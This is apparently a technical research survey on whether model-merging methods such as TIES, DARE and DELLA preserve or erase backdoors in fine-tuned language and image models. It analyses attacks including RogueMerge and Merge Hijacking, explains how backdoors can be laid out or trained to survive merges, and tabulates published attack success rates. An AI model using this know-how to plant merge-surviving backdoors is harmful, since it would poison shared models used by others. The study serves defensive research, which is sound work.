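| 4 | 25% | 40% | 48% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 29% | 41% |

In a merge of four models, TIES preserves more of either backdoor than plain averaging or Task Arithmetic does, even though it deletes 80% of the attacker's changes. This fits the tests in *RogueMerge*, where the older LoBAM attack succeeded more often under TIES than under Task Arithmetic. In a merge of ten models, TIES still preserves more than plain averaging. But Task Arithmetic with a fixed coefficient of 0.4 doesn't dilute the backdoor further as the number of models grows, so it preserves more of the spread backdoor than TIES does and about as much of the concentrated one. The TIES figures somewhat understate how much of the backdoor survives when votes are weighted by size, since larger changes win more often and carry more of the backdoor's effect.

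The useful tasks benefit in the same way. A chart in the slides by Yadav and colleagues shows that, in merges of two to seven tasks, TIES scales better with the number of models than simple averaging or Task Arithmetic. This is partly because TIES protects changes that only one model makes, which include many of a backdoor's changes.

A small change from another model can weaken the backdoor more if it has the same sign as the attacker's change than if it has the opposite sign. If the attacker's change is +0.010 and the only other change is +0.002, both have the elected sign, so TIES averages them to 0.006. If the other change is −0.002, TIES discards it and keeps the attacker's change at 0.010.

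TIES implementations also differ in how they combine the agreeing changes. The version in the FusionBench toolkit adds them by default instead of averaging them, so partners that agree with the attacker no longer dilute its change. The configuration template multiplies the result by 0.5, which would halve a change that only the attacker made. By default, PaddlePaddle's script gives the models equal weights and doesn't normalise them. If it then simply adds the weighted changes, a change made by only one model is diluted because it is divided by the total number of models, as in plain averaging.

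In PEFT, Hugging Face elects the sign before multiplying each model's changes by the weight the user assigned to it. Giving a distrusted adapter a low weight therefore shrinks its changes but doesn't reduce its influence on the vote. In the user guide, Hugging Face recommends starting with weights of 1 and notes that larger values typically work better. The guide's example gives the first of three adapters a weight of 2. If that adapter had a backdoor, any change that only it made would enter the merged model at twice its original size.

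### When does the vote protect?

The vote protects best when the partners were fine-tuned on the same task as the attacker's model. Suppose the useful task moves a weight by +0.003 in all four models, and the backdoor shifts it by −0.008 in the attacker's. The attacker's total change is then −0.005, while the partners' changes add up to +0.009. The positive sign wins, and the merged model doesn't get the backdoor's shift at this weight. The shift would have to be larger than 0.012 to win, because it has to cancel the useful change in its own model and outweigh the same change in the other three. If the vote counted models instead of adding up their changes, the backdoor would lose at this weight regardless of the size of its shift.

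If the backdoor shifts a weight in the same direction as the useful task, the benign models dilute the backdoor but don't outvote it. All four models' changes have the elected sign, so the disjoint mean divides the backdoor's shift by four, as plain averaging would. At weights that the useful task barely changes, the benign models neither outvote nor dilute the backdoor. Trimming sets their changes there to zero, so a large backdoor change is the only one included in the mean.

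Adding partners also helps, but slowly. With 19 partners, under the earlier assumptions, only 14% of the attacker's surviving changes face no opposing change. The disjoint mean leaves the surviving changes at about a quarter of their size on average, compared with a twentieth under plain averaging. These calculations treat the partners as independent, but models on public websites often descend from one another. If two models in a merge come from the same backdoored parent, they may share many of its changes and reinforce each other in the sign election.

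Small backdoor changes are the easiest to outvote. In the example with normally distributed changes, an attacker's change that only just survives trimming loses about a fifth of the time with three partners and about a third of the time with nine, because almost any single opposing change is larger. A backdoor made of small changes can still survive the vote if each one is added to a large useful change, since the vote depends on their sum.

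A stricter rule would keep a change only when all the models agree on its sign. *NegMerge* uses a rule like this for unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. It takes several models fine-tuned with different training settings, keeps only the changes whose signs are consistent across them, and subtracts the result from the original model. In an ordinary merge, requiring every model to have a change with the same sign would stop any backdoor change that only one model makes, but it would also remove most of the useful changes when the models have different tasks. If trimming keeps 20% of each model's changes, with independent positions and random signs, the chance that three other models all match a given change's sign is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

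## Does randomly dropping weight changes, as DARE does, erase a backdoor?

DARE deletes weight changes at random, whatever their size, and enlarges the rest to compensate. On average, this leaves a backdoor exactly as strong as it was. But a merge picks the deletions only once, and that pick can remove a backdoor that depends on a handful of weights or make it several times stronger. A backdoor that depends on thousands of weights survives almost unchanged.

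### The average effect stays the same

In the backdoored model, the change at coordinate j is the sum of a useful part uⱼ and a backdoor part bⱼ. DARE multiplies this sum by zero with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average multiplier is 1, so both parts keep their average size:

E[τ̃ⱼ] = uⱼ + bⱼ

This holds at any drop rate below 1 and for backdoors of any size. Trimming, by contrast, weakened both backdoors in the earlier example.

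In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the argument from the output of one layer to the loss of the whole model. They approximate the change in loss by multiplying the edit to each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, then adding up the results. DARE deletes some weight changes and enlarges the rest, and over very many weights the two effects roughly cancel. The argument doesn't depend on the dataset, so it also covers a loss measured on triggered inputs, with the attacker's answer treated as correct.

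Tang and colleagues also tested what kind of randomness this requires. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they multiplied one group of weight changes by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and the rest by a compensating factor. When they chose the group at random, the model scored 75 to 76 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Choosing the group by the sign of the change made little difference. But when they chose it by the sign of the change multiplied by the slope of the loss, the score fell to 27 in one setting and to almost zero in the other five.

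Dropping weight changes destroys a behaviour when the changes are chosen by what they do for that behaviour. DARE chooses them at random, without running any inputs, so it would drop a larger share of a backdoor's changes than of the others only by chance.

### How much one draw can vary

That chance is easy to calculate. The average square of a change δ after DARE is (1 − p) · δ²/(1 − p)² = δ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of the average, δ², gives the variance:

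Var = δ² · p/(1 − p)

If a backdoor's effect is the sum of N equal changes, the total is N · δ, and the variances of the N independent draws add up. The standard deviation relative to the total is

√(N · δ² · p/(1 − p)) / (N · δ) = √(p / ((1 − p) · N))

At a drop rate of 0.9, the noise is 3/√N. That is 3% for the spread backdoor in the trimming example, which has 10,000 coordinates, and 60% for the concentrated one, which has 25. The concentrated backdoor also has a 0.9²⁵, or 7%, chance of losing all its changes.

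Each surviving change is ten times its original size, so it contributes 40% of the concentrated backdoor's original effect. In 27% of draws, at most one change survives and the backdoor keeps at most 40% of its effect. In another 27%, two survive and it keeps 80%. In the remaining 46%, three or more survive and the backdoor becomes at least 20% stronger than before. In the extreme case, a backdoor in a single coordinate disappears in 90% of draws and becomes ten times as strong in the other 10%.

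If the concentrated backdoor needs half of its original effect to change the model's answer, it works in about 73% of merges. Within any one merged model, it tends to work on either nearly all triggered inputs or hardly any, which an average over many merges would not show.

DARE also randomly drops useful changes at the same weights, which in the example adds noise of about 30% to the effect of either backdoor. The noise is smaller in larger networks. With a million weights instead of 10,000, and the same proportion carrying each backdoor, the noise from the useful changes falls to 3%. The concentrated backdoor then occupies 2,500 weights, and its own noise falls from 60% to 6%. Language models have billions of weights, so a backdoor could occupy a tiny fraction of them and still survive DARE.

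### Trimming and random dropping favour opposite layouts

Concentration protects a backdoor from trimming and exposes it to random dropping. All the backdoors in this table have the same Euclidean norm, 10, in the 10,000-coordinate example:

| Coordinates changed | Change at each | Average effect left by trimming to the top 20% | Noise from dropping the backdoor's own changes, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
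| 10,000 | 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 68% | 15% |
| 100 | 1 | 75% | 30% |
| 25 | 2 | 92% | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% | 300% |

The attacker doesn't know which filter the merge will use, and no layout is best against both. But spreading the backdoor widely is enough to survive either filter if the backdoor still works at two-thirds of its strength.

An experiment on ordinary learning shows the same conflict. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer network on photographs and then fine-tuned it to read house numbers. Random dropping did less harm when they penalised the squares of the weight changes, which discourages large ones. Penalising the absolute sizes of the changes instead, which concentrates the learning in fewer weights, made trimming by size less harmful.

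There is little direct evidence on how concentrated real backdoors are. Zhang and colleagues think that backdoors depend on "precise, sparse parameter activations", because their backdoor attack needed stronger protection against interference than their jailbreaking attack did. This is an inference from the attacks' behavior rather than a count of the weights involved. The models they merged were also fine-tuned with LoRA. The product of LoRA's two small matrices normally has almost no zero entries, so the backdoor is unlikely to have depended on a few isolated weights.

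*Backdoor Vectors* describes an attack on image classifiers that merges several backdoor vectors into a single "sparse" one. Even a sparse vector could have many nonzero coordinates. For example, 1% of a network with 100 million weights is a million weights. If they all contributed equally, the noise at a drop rate of 0.9 would be 0.3%.

### What rescaling contributes

Without rescaling, DARE would multiply the average effect of every change by 1 − p, where p is the drop rate. At a drop rate of 0.9, a backdoor and the useful task would each keep only a tenth of their effect. Deep and colleagues tested this on a single fine-tuned model. Without rescaling, its score fell from 39.7 at a drop rate of 0.3 to 13.0 at 0.7 and 2.4 at 0.8. With rescaling, it stayed between 43 and 49 at every rate they tried up to 0.9. Yu and colleagues saw noticeable harm from dropping 30% or 40% of the changes without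 rescaling.

Rescaling therefore compensates for the dropped changes in both the backdoor and the useful task. Hugging Face's PEFT library has a pruning function that can select changes by size or at random, and its rescaling option is off by default. Calling that function directly for random pruning, without turning rescaling on, weakens both the backdoor and the useful task.

The standard factor, 1/(1 − p), isn't always best. It keeps the average right, but at high drop rates it also magnifies the noise. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, then dropped 99% of the weight changes. With the standard factor of 100, accuracy fell from 90% to 51%, about what guessing would give. With a smaller factor, chosen on validation data, accuracy was 86%.

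The best factor for that task was about 30, so the average weight change kept only 30% of its original size. A backdoor in the same model would also keep 30% of its average effect. Tuning the factor can therefore weaken a backdoor, but only as much as a merging coefficient of 0.3 would.

### When DARE damages anything the model has learned

Yu and colleagues justified DARE by the average output, which doesn't limit the error in a single draw. Deng and colleagues give a bound on that error for one unit of a linear layer. Write cⱼ for the change to the unit's j-th weight multiplied by the corresponding input. For drop rates above 0.5, their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

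√(2 · ln(2/γ)) · √(p/(1 − p)) · √(Σⱼ cⱼ²)

The product of the last two factors is the standard deviation derived above, extended to unequal contributions. The error grows with the drop rate and with the sum of the squared contributions. A few large contributions have a larger sum of squares than many small ones with the same total, so the error is larger when the contributions are uneven.

The bound is too tight for a backdoor in a single coordinate. At a drop rate of 0.9, it implies that the error will be at most about 8.1 times the original contribution with 95% probability. But in one draw out of ten, DARE multiplies that contribution by ten, an error of nine times the original. The bound is more reliable for behaviour that many weights share.

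Deng and colleagues' experiments show how quickly high drop rates can do damage. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for four models fine-tuned for mathematics:

| Model | No dropping | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0 |
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 0 |

DARE fails at much lower drop rates when the weight changes are large. The changes in MetaMath-llema-7B averaged 0.017, while most of those in Yu and colleagues' models were within 0.002. Randomly dropping 10% of MetaMath-llema-7B's changes cut its GSM8K score from 64.5 to 51, and dropping 30% cut it to zero. Trimming the smallest 30% instead left a score of 61. In a model like this, random dropping would probably damage a backdoor that trimming would leave intact, but it would also ruin the model's useful ability.

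DARE also does more damage when applied to the two LoRA matrices instead of their product. Each entry in the product is a sum of terms, and each term multiplies one number from each matrix. At a drop rate of 0.9, both numbers survive only 1% of the time, and their product is then a hundred times too large. The noise in each term is about ten times the term's size (√99), compared with three times when DARE is applied to the product. When Deng and colleagues used this drop rate in LoRA modules, BERT's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by converting their LoRA models to full weights before merging.

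These failures offer little protection in practice, because whoever is merging will notice that the useful task has broken and choose a lower drop rate. DARE erases a backdoor without ruining the model only if the backdoor is more fragile than the useful task. This could happen in a very large model like the 70-billion-weight WizardMath, which still worked at a drop rate of 0.99. At that rate, a backdoor in 25 coordinates has a 78% chance of being erased completely. A backdoor spread across many coordinates would still survive, with about 10% noise in the example.

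### The drop rates people choose

Drop rates of 0.9 and above show how redundant the weight changes are, but people often merge with much lower rates. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3 for DARE and only 0.1 for DARE followed by TIES. The example configurations in FusionBench's documentation use 0.5. Deep and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that gave the best merged model, which again favours rates at which learned behaviour survives.

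At the lower rates, even the concentrated backdoor is fairly safe:

| Drop rate | Noise, spread backdoor | Noise, concentrated backdoor | Chance that the concentrated one vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 199% | 78% |

At a drop rate of 0.5, DARE would still erase a backdoor stored in a single coordinate half the time. But if ten coordinates each carry a full copy of the backdoor, DARE has to drop all ten to erase it, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

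### Dropping before a sign election

DARE-TIES replaces trimming with random dropping before the sign election. Sparser task vectors overlap less often, so changes from the other models are less likely to outvote the backdoor's. If each of four models keeps a random 10% of its changes, a surviving backdoor change has an 86% chance of meeting no opposing change, compared with 73% when each model keeps 20%.

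The disjoint mean then leaves most of these changes undiluted. The rough formula used earlier for TIES gives the average share of a backdoor's effect that survives, for N models and a merging coefficient of 1:

(1 − pᴺ) / ((1 − p) × N)

At a drop rate of 0.9, this is 86% for four models and 65% for ten. At a drop rate of 0.5, it falls to 47% and 20%, because more of the partners' changes remain and are included in the average. Dropping more changes therefore makes the backdoor stronger on average in DARE-TIES, but makes the result of any single merge less predictable.

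The enlargement can also distort the vote when models have different drop rates. If a user gives a distrusted model a drop rate of 0.9 and the others 0.5, DARE enlarges the distrusted model's surviving changes tenfold and the others' only twofold. In a vote weighted by size, each of the distrusted model's surviving changes then counts five times as much relative to the others as it would with equal drop rates.

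Some versions also trim after dropping. FusionBench's example for DARE-TIES first drops half of the changes and then trims to the top 20% of all coordinates, or the largest 40% of the survivors. In the example with normally distributed changes, the spread backdoor keeps 87% of its average effect after both steps, compared with 65% after trimming alone, even though the same number of changes remains. This is because trimming has fewer changes left to remove, and rescaling makes up for the dropped ones.

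### DELLA reduces the risk for large changes

DELLA also preserves the average, but it drops larger changes less often, which alters the noise. Suppose the average drop rate is 0.9, with 0.85 for the largest changes and 0.95 for the smallest. If the concentrated backdoor's 25 changes are among the largest in their rows, its noise falls from 60% to about 48%, and its chance of vanishing falls from 7% to 2%. The spread backdoor's noise stays at about 3%.

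DELLA therefore eases the attacker's dilemma a little, because large changes are less likely to be dropped than under DARE, and small ones keep their average effect, which trimming would remove. The same properties help DELLA preserve useful abilities better than DARE does. When Deep and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes in a single model, it scored 49.1 with DELLA and 46.4 with DARE. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts after merging with either method.

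### Nobody has published the variation between draws

Zhang and colleagues give a single success rate for each combination of merging method and prompt set, with no spread across repeated random draws. *Merge Hijacking* also includes attacks on DARE and DELLA merges, but no published study appears to report how much attack success changes from one draw to the next. One successful merge is weak evidence that a backdoor survives consistently, because a backdoor that fails in 27% of draws, like the concentrated one in the example, would still work in a single test 73% of the time.

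Deng and colleagues did repeat their tests on useful tasks. With 99% of the weight changes dropped, BERT's scores over four runs had a standard deviation of 6.1 points on identifying paraphrases, but only 1.1 points on rating how similar two sentences were. Variation can thus differ between behaviours learned by the same kind of model, and a backdoor may well vary more or less than the useful task learned alongside it. Measuring the backdoor's variation would only require merging the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, with no further training.

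## What attack success rates have been measured after TIES and DARE merges?

Published attack success rates after TIES and DARE merges range from 0% to 100%, mostly because the attacks differ. Backdoors created by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples with a fixed trigger nearly always fail after a merge. Backdoors designed to withstand merging usually work on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Both patterns also appear under Task Arithmetic, which, unlike TIES and DARE, doesn't discard any parameter changes.

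The table draws on two papers about language models, *Merge Hijacking* and one by Zhang and colleagues, and three about image classifiers: *BadMerging*, *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent on the attacker's own task and, after the slash, on tasks from partner models. A dash marks a combination with no published figure.

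| Attack | Tested by | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, language | Zhang and colleagues | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Merge Hijacking, language | Zhang and colleagues | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| LoBAM, language | Zhang and colleagues | 13 / 38.7 | 26 / 69.7 | – | 45 / 73.7 |
| RogueMerge, language | Zhang and colleagues | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 96.3 | 100 / 100 |
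| Ordinary poisoning, language | *Merge Hijacking* | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Merge Hijacking, language | *Merge Hijacking* | 100 / 100 | – | 94.6 / 94.1 | 95.4 / 96.5 |
| Ordinary poisoning, images | *BadMerging* | 5.0 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 0.4 | – | – |
| BadMerging, images | *BadMerging* | 98.1 / 96.3 | 99.3 / 90.3 | – | – |
| LoBAM, images | Yin and colleagues | 99.4 / 99.0 | 98.1 / 99.7 | – | – |
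| TrojViT in two of six models, images | *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect* | 92.8 / 33.9 | 99.4 / 21.4 | – | – |

### Four language models, one of them backdoored

Zhang and colleagues, who published the RogueMerge attack in June 2026, made the widest comparison of merge rules on language models. They fine-tuned the four Llama-3-8B models mentioned earlier on 20,000 examples each, using a different task for each model: following instructions, mathematics, questions in many languages and medical questions. The attacker supplied the instruction-following model. The researchers merged the four models at each method's default settings and put the trigger into 100 test prompts per task. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact web address the attacker had chosen. Merges of benign models never produced that address, so the baseline success rate is 0%.

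Backdoors planted by ordinary poisoned fine-tuning worked on about 100% of triggered prompts before the merge. After merging with Task Arithmetic, TIES, DELLA or AIM (which rescales weight changes according to the model's internal activity), they worked on none of the 400 prompts, so the true rate is probably below 1%.

LoBAM, which enlarges the backdoor vector before the upload, did better, especially under TIES. It did best under DELLA, with attack success rates of 45% on the attacker's own task and 73.7% on the partners' tasks. Zhang and colleagues computed LoBAM's backdoor vector from a separate dataset, such as mathematics, so the backdoor may respond best to prompts of that kind, which could explain the higher rate on the partners' tasks.

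On the attacker's own task, the attack success rates of 13% under Task Arithmetic and 26% under TIES were measured on only 100 prompts, and a different sample could plausibly move either figure by six to nine points. The gap on the partners' tasks was measured on 300 prompts and is much too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but it comes from one set of merged models rather than an average over many.

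LoBAM also damaged the model that the attacker would upload. That model's instruction-following score was 71% of the base model's, while a clean fine-tuned model's was 226%. Anyone choosing models by performance would probably reject it.

RogueMerge's upload scored 232%, slightly better than the clean model. Its backdoor worked on all 100 prompts from the attacker's own task under all six merge rules. On 300 prompts from the partners' tasks, it worked 99.3% of the time under TIES, 98.3% under Model Breadcrumbs and 96.3% under DARE. Zhang and colleagues report DARE and Model Breadcrumbs results only for RogueMerge and benign merges, so their comparison doesn't show how weaker attacks would do under those two rules.

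All of these TIES and DARE figures come from one base model, but Zhang and colleagues also tested others under Task Arithmetic. The backdoor worked on 100% of prompts with Granite-3.3-8B and 79.2% with Qwen3. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it worked on 73% of prompts from the attacker's task and 88.7% of other prompts. On Llama-3-8B, success across all tasks fell from 99.3% to 84.3% when the partner models came from a version of the base model with extra pre-training. It fell to 85.5% when the researchers raised the partners' merging coefficients from 0.3 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Even a backdoor designed for merging can become less reliable without any filter.

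### How RogueMerge prepares for an unknown merge

RogueMerge trains a backdoor to work in simulated merged models, whereas ordinary poisoned fine-tuning trains it to work in the model being fine-tuned. At each training step, the attacker scales the task vector by a random merging coefficient and adds a small disturbance to the weights to simulate the other models' changes. A quick estimate of which direction would weaken the backdoor most determines the direction of the disturbance. Training then adjusts the task vector so that the backdoor works and the model stays useful despite this disturbance. It also makes the attack less sensitive to small variations in the prompts.

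Zhang and colleagues also tried random disturbances to the weights, but these prepared the attack poorly. A language model has billions of weights, so changing them in a random direction will almost never interfere much with the backdoor. Searching for the worst direction finds weak points that random sampling misses. After enough training, the backdoor should sit in a flat region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights hardly affect it.

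The simulation only scales and adds task vectors, as in Task Arithmetic. It omits trimming, sign election and random dropping, but this may not matter much. Whatever these steps do to the attacker's task vector, we can describe the result as a scaled copy of that vector plus some disturbance. A backdoor that tolerates a wide range of disturbances may therefore survive steps that the attacker never simulated.

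Zhang and colleagues also attribute the survival to RogueMerge encoding the backdoor along "functional directions", meaning combinations of weight changes that produce the behaviour, without depending on unusually large changes. The Model Breadcrumbs result supports this, since that method deletes the largest changes in each layer and the backdoor still worked on at least 98% of prompts. But the total size of the task vector does matter, because capping its length considerably weakened the backdoor in one of their defence tests. The evidence is good that RogueMerge doesn't rely on a few outliers, but weaker for the broader claim that size is unimportant.

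### TIES in image classifiers

*BadMerging* reports merges of six image classifiers, one of which had a backdoor. All six were fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Before merging, the BadNets attack, which poisons the training data with a fixed patch, worked on 100% of images with the patch. After merging, it worked on 5.0% under Task Arithmetic and 2.0% under TIES. The rates were about 0.2% without any attack, so the backdoor still had a small effect.

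The BadMerging attack, which accounts for merging in both its trigger and its training, had a 99.3% success rate under TIES on the attacker's own task. On a partner's task, recognising car models, the rate was 90.3%, six points lower than under Task Arithmetic. In tests with target classes from four other partner tasks, the rate under TIES was between 96.9% and 99.6%, always within about two points of the rate under Task Arithmetic.

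Yin and colleagues found similarly high rates for LoBAM on a larger CLIP model. Across three sets of six tasks, LoBAM worked on 95% to 100% of triggered images under TIES and 97% to 100% under Task Arithmetic. Success rates this high show little about the effect of the merge rule, because a weakened backdoor may still be strong enough to work.

Yin and colleagues also tested BadMerging with LoRA fine-tuning, which moves the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. This weaker attack is more informative because a defence could stop it more easily. On the attacker's own task, its success rate over the three sets of tasks averaged 50% under Task Arithmetic and 51% under TIES. On a partner's task, it averaged 39% under Task Arithmetic and 50% under TIES. TIES had the higher rate in three of the six individual comparisons and the lower rate in the other three. If TIES trimming or voting were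 a strong defence, these results should have shown it.

The results in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* look worse for TIES. In its main experiment, which used the smaller of two CLIP models, two of the six classifiers carried a backdoor from TrojViT, an attack on this type of image network that wasn't designed to survive merging. Attack success on those two classifiers' tasks, which involve satellite and aerial photographs, averaged 99.2% before merging, 92.8% after a Task Arithmetic merge, and 99.4% after TIES. The most accurate merge, which learns a separate coefficient for each layer and masks conflicting changes, still had an attack success rate of 70.8%.

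Unlike the language-model results, these rates need to be corrected for a baseline, because clean classifiers already gave the attacker's answer on 33.2% of the triggered images for the same two tasks. The backdoors raised that rate by about 60 percentage points under Task Arithmetic, 66 under TIES and 38 under the best-performing merge.

The high baseline also suggests that TrojViT may survive merging when BadNets doesn't because its trigger seems able to mislead clean classifiers to some extent, making it less dependent on the attacker's weight changes. Results in *BadMerging* hint at the same explanation. Among the older attacks tested there, the one that optimises its trigger during fine-tuning reached 20.9% under Task Arithmetic, and the others reached at most 8.4%. TrojViT also had the advantage of two backdoored models instead of one.

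TIES did somewhat better than Task Arithmetic at keeping these backdoors from spreading to the four benign tasks. Clean classifiers gave the attacker's answer on an average of 20.5% of triggered images in those tasks. The rate rose to 33.9% after Task Arithmetic but only to 21.4% after TIES. Most of the difference came from two digit-reading tasks, on which the TIES merge was also more accurate. For example, it read 85.1% of ordinary house numbers correctly, compared with 67.8% for Task Arithmetic. A classifier that recognises digits more confidently is probably harder to push into the wrong answer.

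This advantage didn't last when four of the six classifiers carried backdoors. On the house-number task, whose own classifier was still clean, attack success was 89% under both Task Arithmetic and TIES. On the four tasks with backdoored classifiers, it averaged 75.2% under Task Arithmetic and 92.4% under TIES.

### Language models under DARE

None of the three image papers has DARE results in its main comparisons, so the evidence on DARE comes from language models. Besides the RogueMerge figures, there are results from *Merge Hijacking*, which used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B as base models. Each merge combined three models, one of them malicious, that had been fine-tuned for short classification tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same.

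The Merge Hijacking attack worked on every triggered input under Task Arithmetic. Its success rate was 93% to 96% under DARE, depending on the base model and task, 94% to 97% under DELLA, and 89% to 93% under Model Breadcrumbs. The DARE merges used a drop rate of only 0.2, a much milder test than a rate of 0.9.

The same paper's LoBAM results show DARE's effect more clearly, because the attack only partly succeeded on two of the base models. At the lower of two strengths, its average success rate on Qwen-7B was 75.5% under Task Arithmetic and 73.9% under DARE. On Mistral-7B, the averages were 86.6% and 85.1%. These differences of about 1.5 points fit the earlier calculation that low drop rates add little noise. Under Model Breadcrumbs, which deletes changes without enlarging the rest, the averages were 72.0% on Qwen-7B and 79.4% on Mistral-7B.

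No published test seems to vary the drop rate and measure attack success at each rate. The existing results show that mild dropping hardly affects a backdoor and that one strong attack survives DARE at its default settings, but not how well a weaker backdoor would survive a drop rate of 0.9.

### Why ordinary backdoors fail

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) found that merging weakens ordinary backdoors even without a filter. The paper proposed cleaning up a suspect model by averaging it with other models for the same task.

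*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* reports a merge of six classifiers, two of them with TrojViT backdoors, plus a clean classifier for each of the two backdoored tasks. Average attack success was 29.5%, compared with 53.8% for a plain average of the original six classifiers and 24.8% for clean classifiers on their own, so the added classifiers removed most of the backdoors' effect. Part of this is dilution, since each of eight models has a smaller share of the average than each of six.

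Scaling probably explains most of the failures of ordinary poisoning too. *BadMerging* attributes them to the merging coefficient, which shrinks the attacker's changes until the trigger no longer controls the answer. In a language model, small errors also accumulate from token to token. If the weakened backdoor produces each token of the attacker's text with 80% probability, given that the earlier ones are right, a five-token text appears in full only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of their exact-match backdoors to this kind of accumulation.

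Merging also lowers performance on the attacker's useful task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning raised the instruction-following score from 20.3 to 45.9, but a benign Task Arithmetic merge reduced it to 29.7, leaving only 37% of the improvement. Unlike a useful ability, which can survive partially, a backdoor doesn't work at all if it becomes too weak to change the answer.

Merging can also create harmful behavior. *From Purity to Peril* (2025) presents MergeBackdoor, which trains models whose attack success is no better than random guessing before they are merged and close to 100% afterwards. TrojanMerge is a related attack that needs no trigger. In tests that included TIES and DARE, language models that passed safety checks individually gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time after merging, compared with a baseline of 1.9%.

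### Why Merge Hijacking scores both 100% and 0%

*Merge Hijacking* reports a 100% success rate for its attack on Llama-3-8B under Task Arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues tested the same attack on the same base model with the same merge rule and got 0%. Neither test used a filter, so the discrepancy must come from differences in the attack, the tasks or the scoring.

The models in the original tests were trained on only 500 examples per task, with normal answers of a word or two, and the attacker's answer was a single fixed word. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 examples per model and tasks with longer answers, and their target was a web address that had to appear exactly. *Merge Hijacking* reports that success falls as the target text gets longer, so the longer target probably accounts for some of the gap.

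The amount of training could matter more. The attacker puts a backdoor vector into the base model, then fine-tunes the result on a chosen task. With 40 times as many examples, that fine-tuning has more opportunity to overwrite or interfere with the backdoor, and the partner models probably move further from the base model too. Zhang and colleagues kept the attack's original settings, which suited lightly trained models. They say tuning those settings for each objective brought only marginal gains.

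They also derived the backdoor vector from one dataset instead of four. In the original paper, using one dataset lowered the attack success rate from 100% to about 87%, so this can be only a small part of the explanation.

Harder tasks alone don't explain the failure either. In the original paper's tests, the attack still worked on 97% of mathematics problems and 93% of programming problems after a merge with a published programming model. It succeeded 77% to 81% of the time after a merge with two published mathematics models developed outside the experiment.

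Merge Hijacking probably works only when its backdoor vector is strong enough relative to the other training. LoBAM's results in the *Merge Hijacking* tests on Llama-3-8B support this, since it succeeded on 0.4% of inputs at one strength and on 100% at a strength 75% higher. A single success rate can therefore depend as much on how well the experimenters matched an attack to their models as on the attack itself. This is a particular concern when a paper tests older attacks to show that a new one is better.

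### The merge rules also differ in strength

The same sensitivity makes it risky to compare merge rules by their attack success rates, because the rules may add the attacker's changes to the base model at different strengths. This strength can be described by an effective coefficient, the share of the backdoor's original effect that ends up in the merged model. The effective coefficient is λ for Task Arithmetic and, on average, for DARE.

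Zhang and colleagues used a default coefficient of 0.3 for Task Arithmetic. In the earlier example with normally distributed changes, a TIES merge of four models with λ = 1 had an effective coefficient of 0.48 for a spread backdoor and 0.68 for a concentrated one. If Zhang and colleagues used the default λ = 1 for TIES, the backdoor would have been 1.6 to 2.3 times as strong as under Task Arithmetic. An increase of that size can take LoBAM from failure to complete success, so it could easily explain why LoBAM's success rate rose from 38.7% to 69.7% on the partners' tasks.

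*BadMerging* gives λ = 0.3 for both TIES and Task Arithmetic. At that value, in the same six-model example, TIES has an effective coefficient of only about 0.12 for a spread backdoor and 0.17 for a concentrated one, compared with 0.3 under Task Arithmetic. If the software adds the agreeing changes instead of averaging them, the TIES figures rise to roughly 0.20 and 0.28 before the vote removes anything, still below 0.3.

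Older attacks succeeded less often under TIES than under Task Arithmetic in those tests. The success rate of the strongest, which optimises its trigger during fine-tuning, fell from 20.9% to 12.9% in one set of tasks and from 25.1% to 5.5% in another. The paper notes that TIES merges were closer to the base model. But the success rate of a partial version of BadMerging, which relies only on a trigger optimised to mislead the base model, rose from 18.2% under Task Arithmetic to 52.3% under TIES.

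Performance on ordinary tasks gives a rough check on whether two merges are equally strong. In Zhang and colleagues' benign merges, the instruction-following score was 29.7 under both Task Arithmetic and TIES, and 33.0 under DELLA. DELLA's higher score fits a stronger merge, and LoBAM also did best under DELLA. The equal scores for Task Arithmetic and TIES make it harder to explain LoBAM's different results under those two methods by merge strength alone. TIES may have preserved LoBAM's enlarged changes better than those from ordinary fine-tuning, which are smaller and more likely to fall below the trimming threshold.

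Zhang and colleagues also tested jailbreaking prompts, which try to bypass a model's safety training, on merges of five benign models, one of which had been trained for safety. Prompts from three public collections succeeded 18.3% of the time under Task Arithmetic and 36.3% under TIES. Since the models had no backdoor for TIES to preserve, its rate was presumably higher because it kept less of the safety training.

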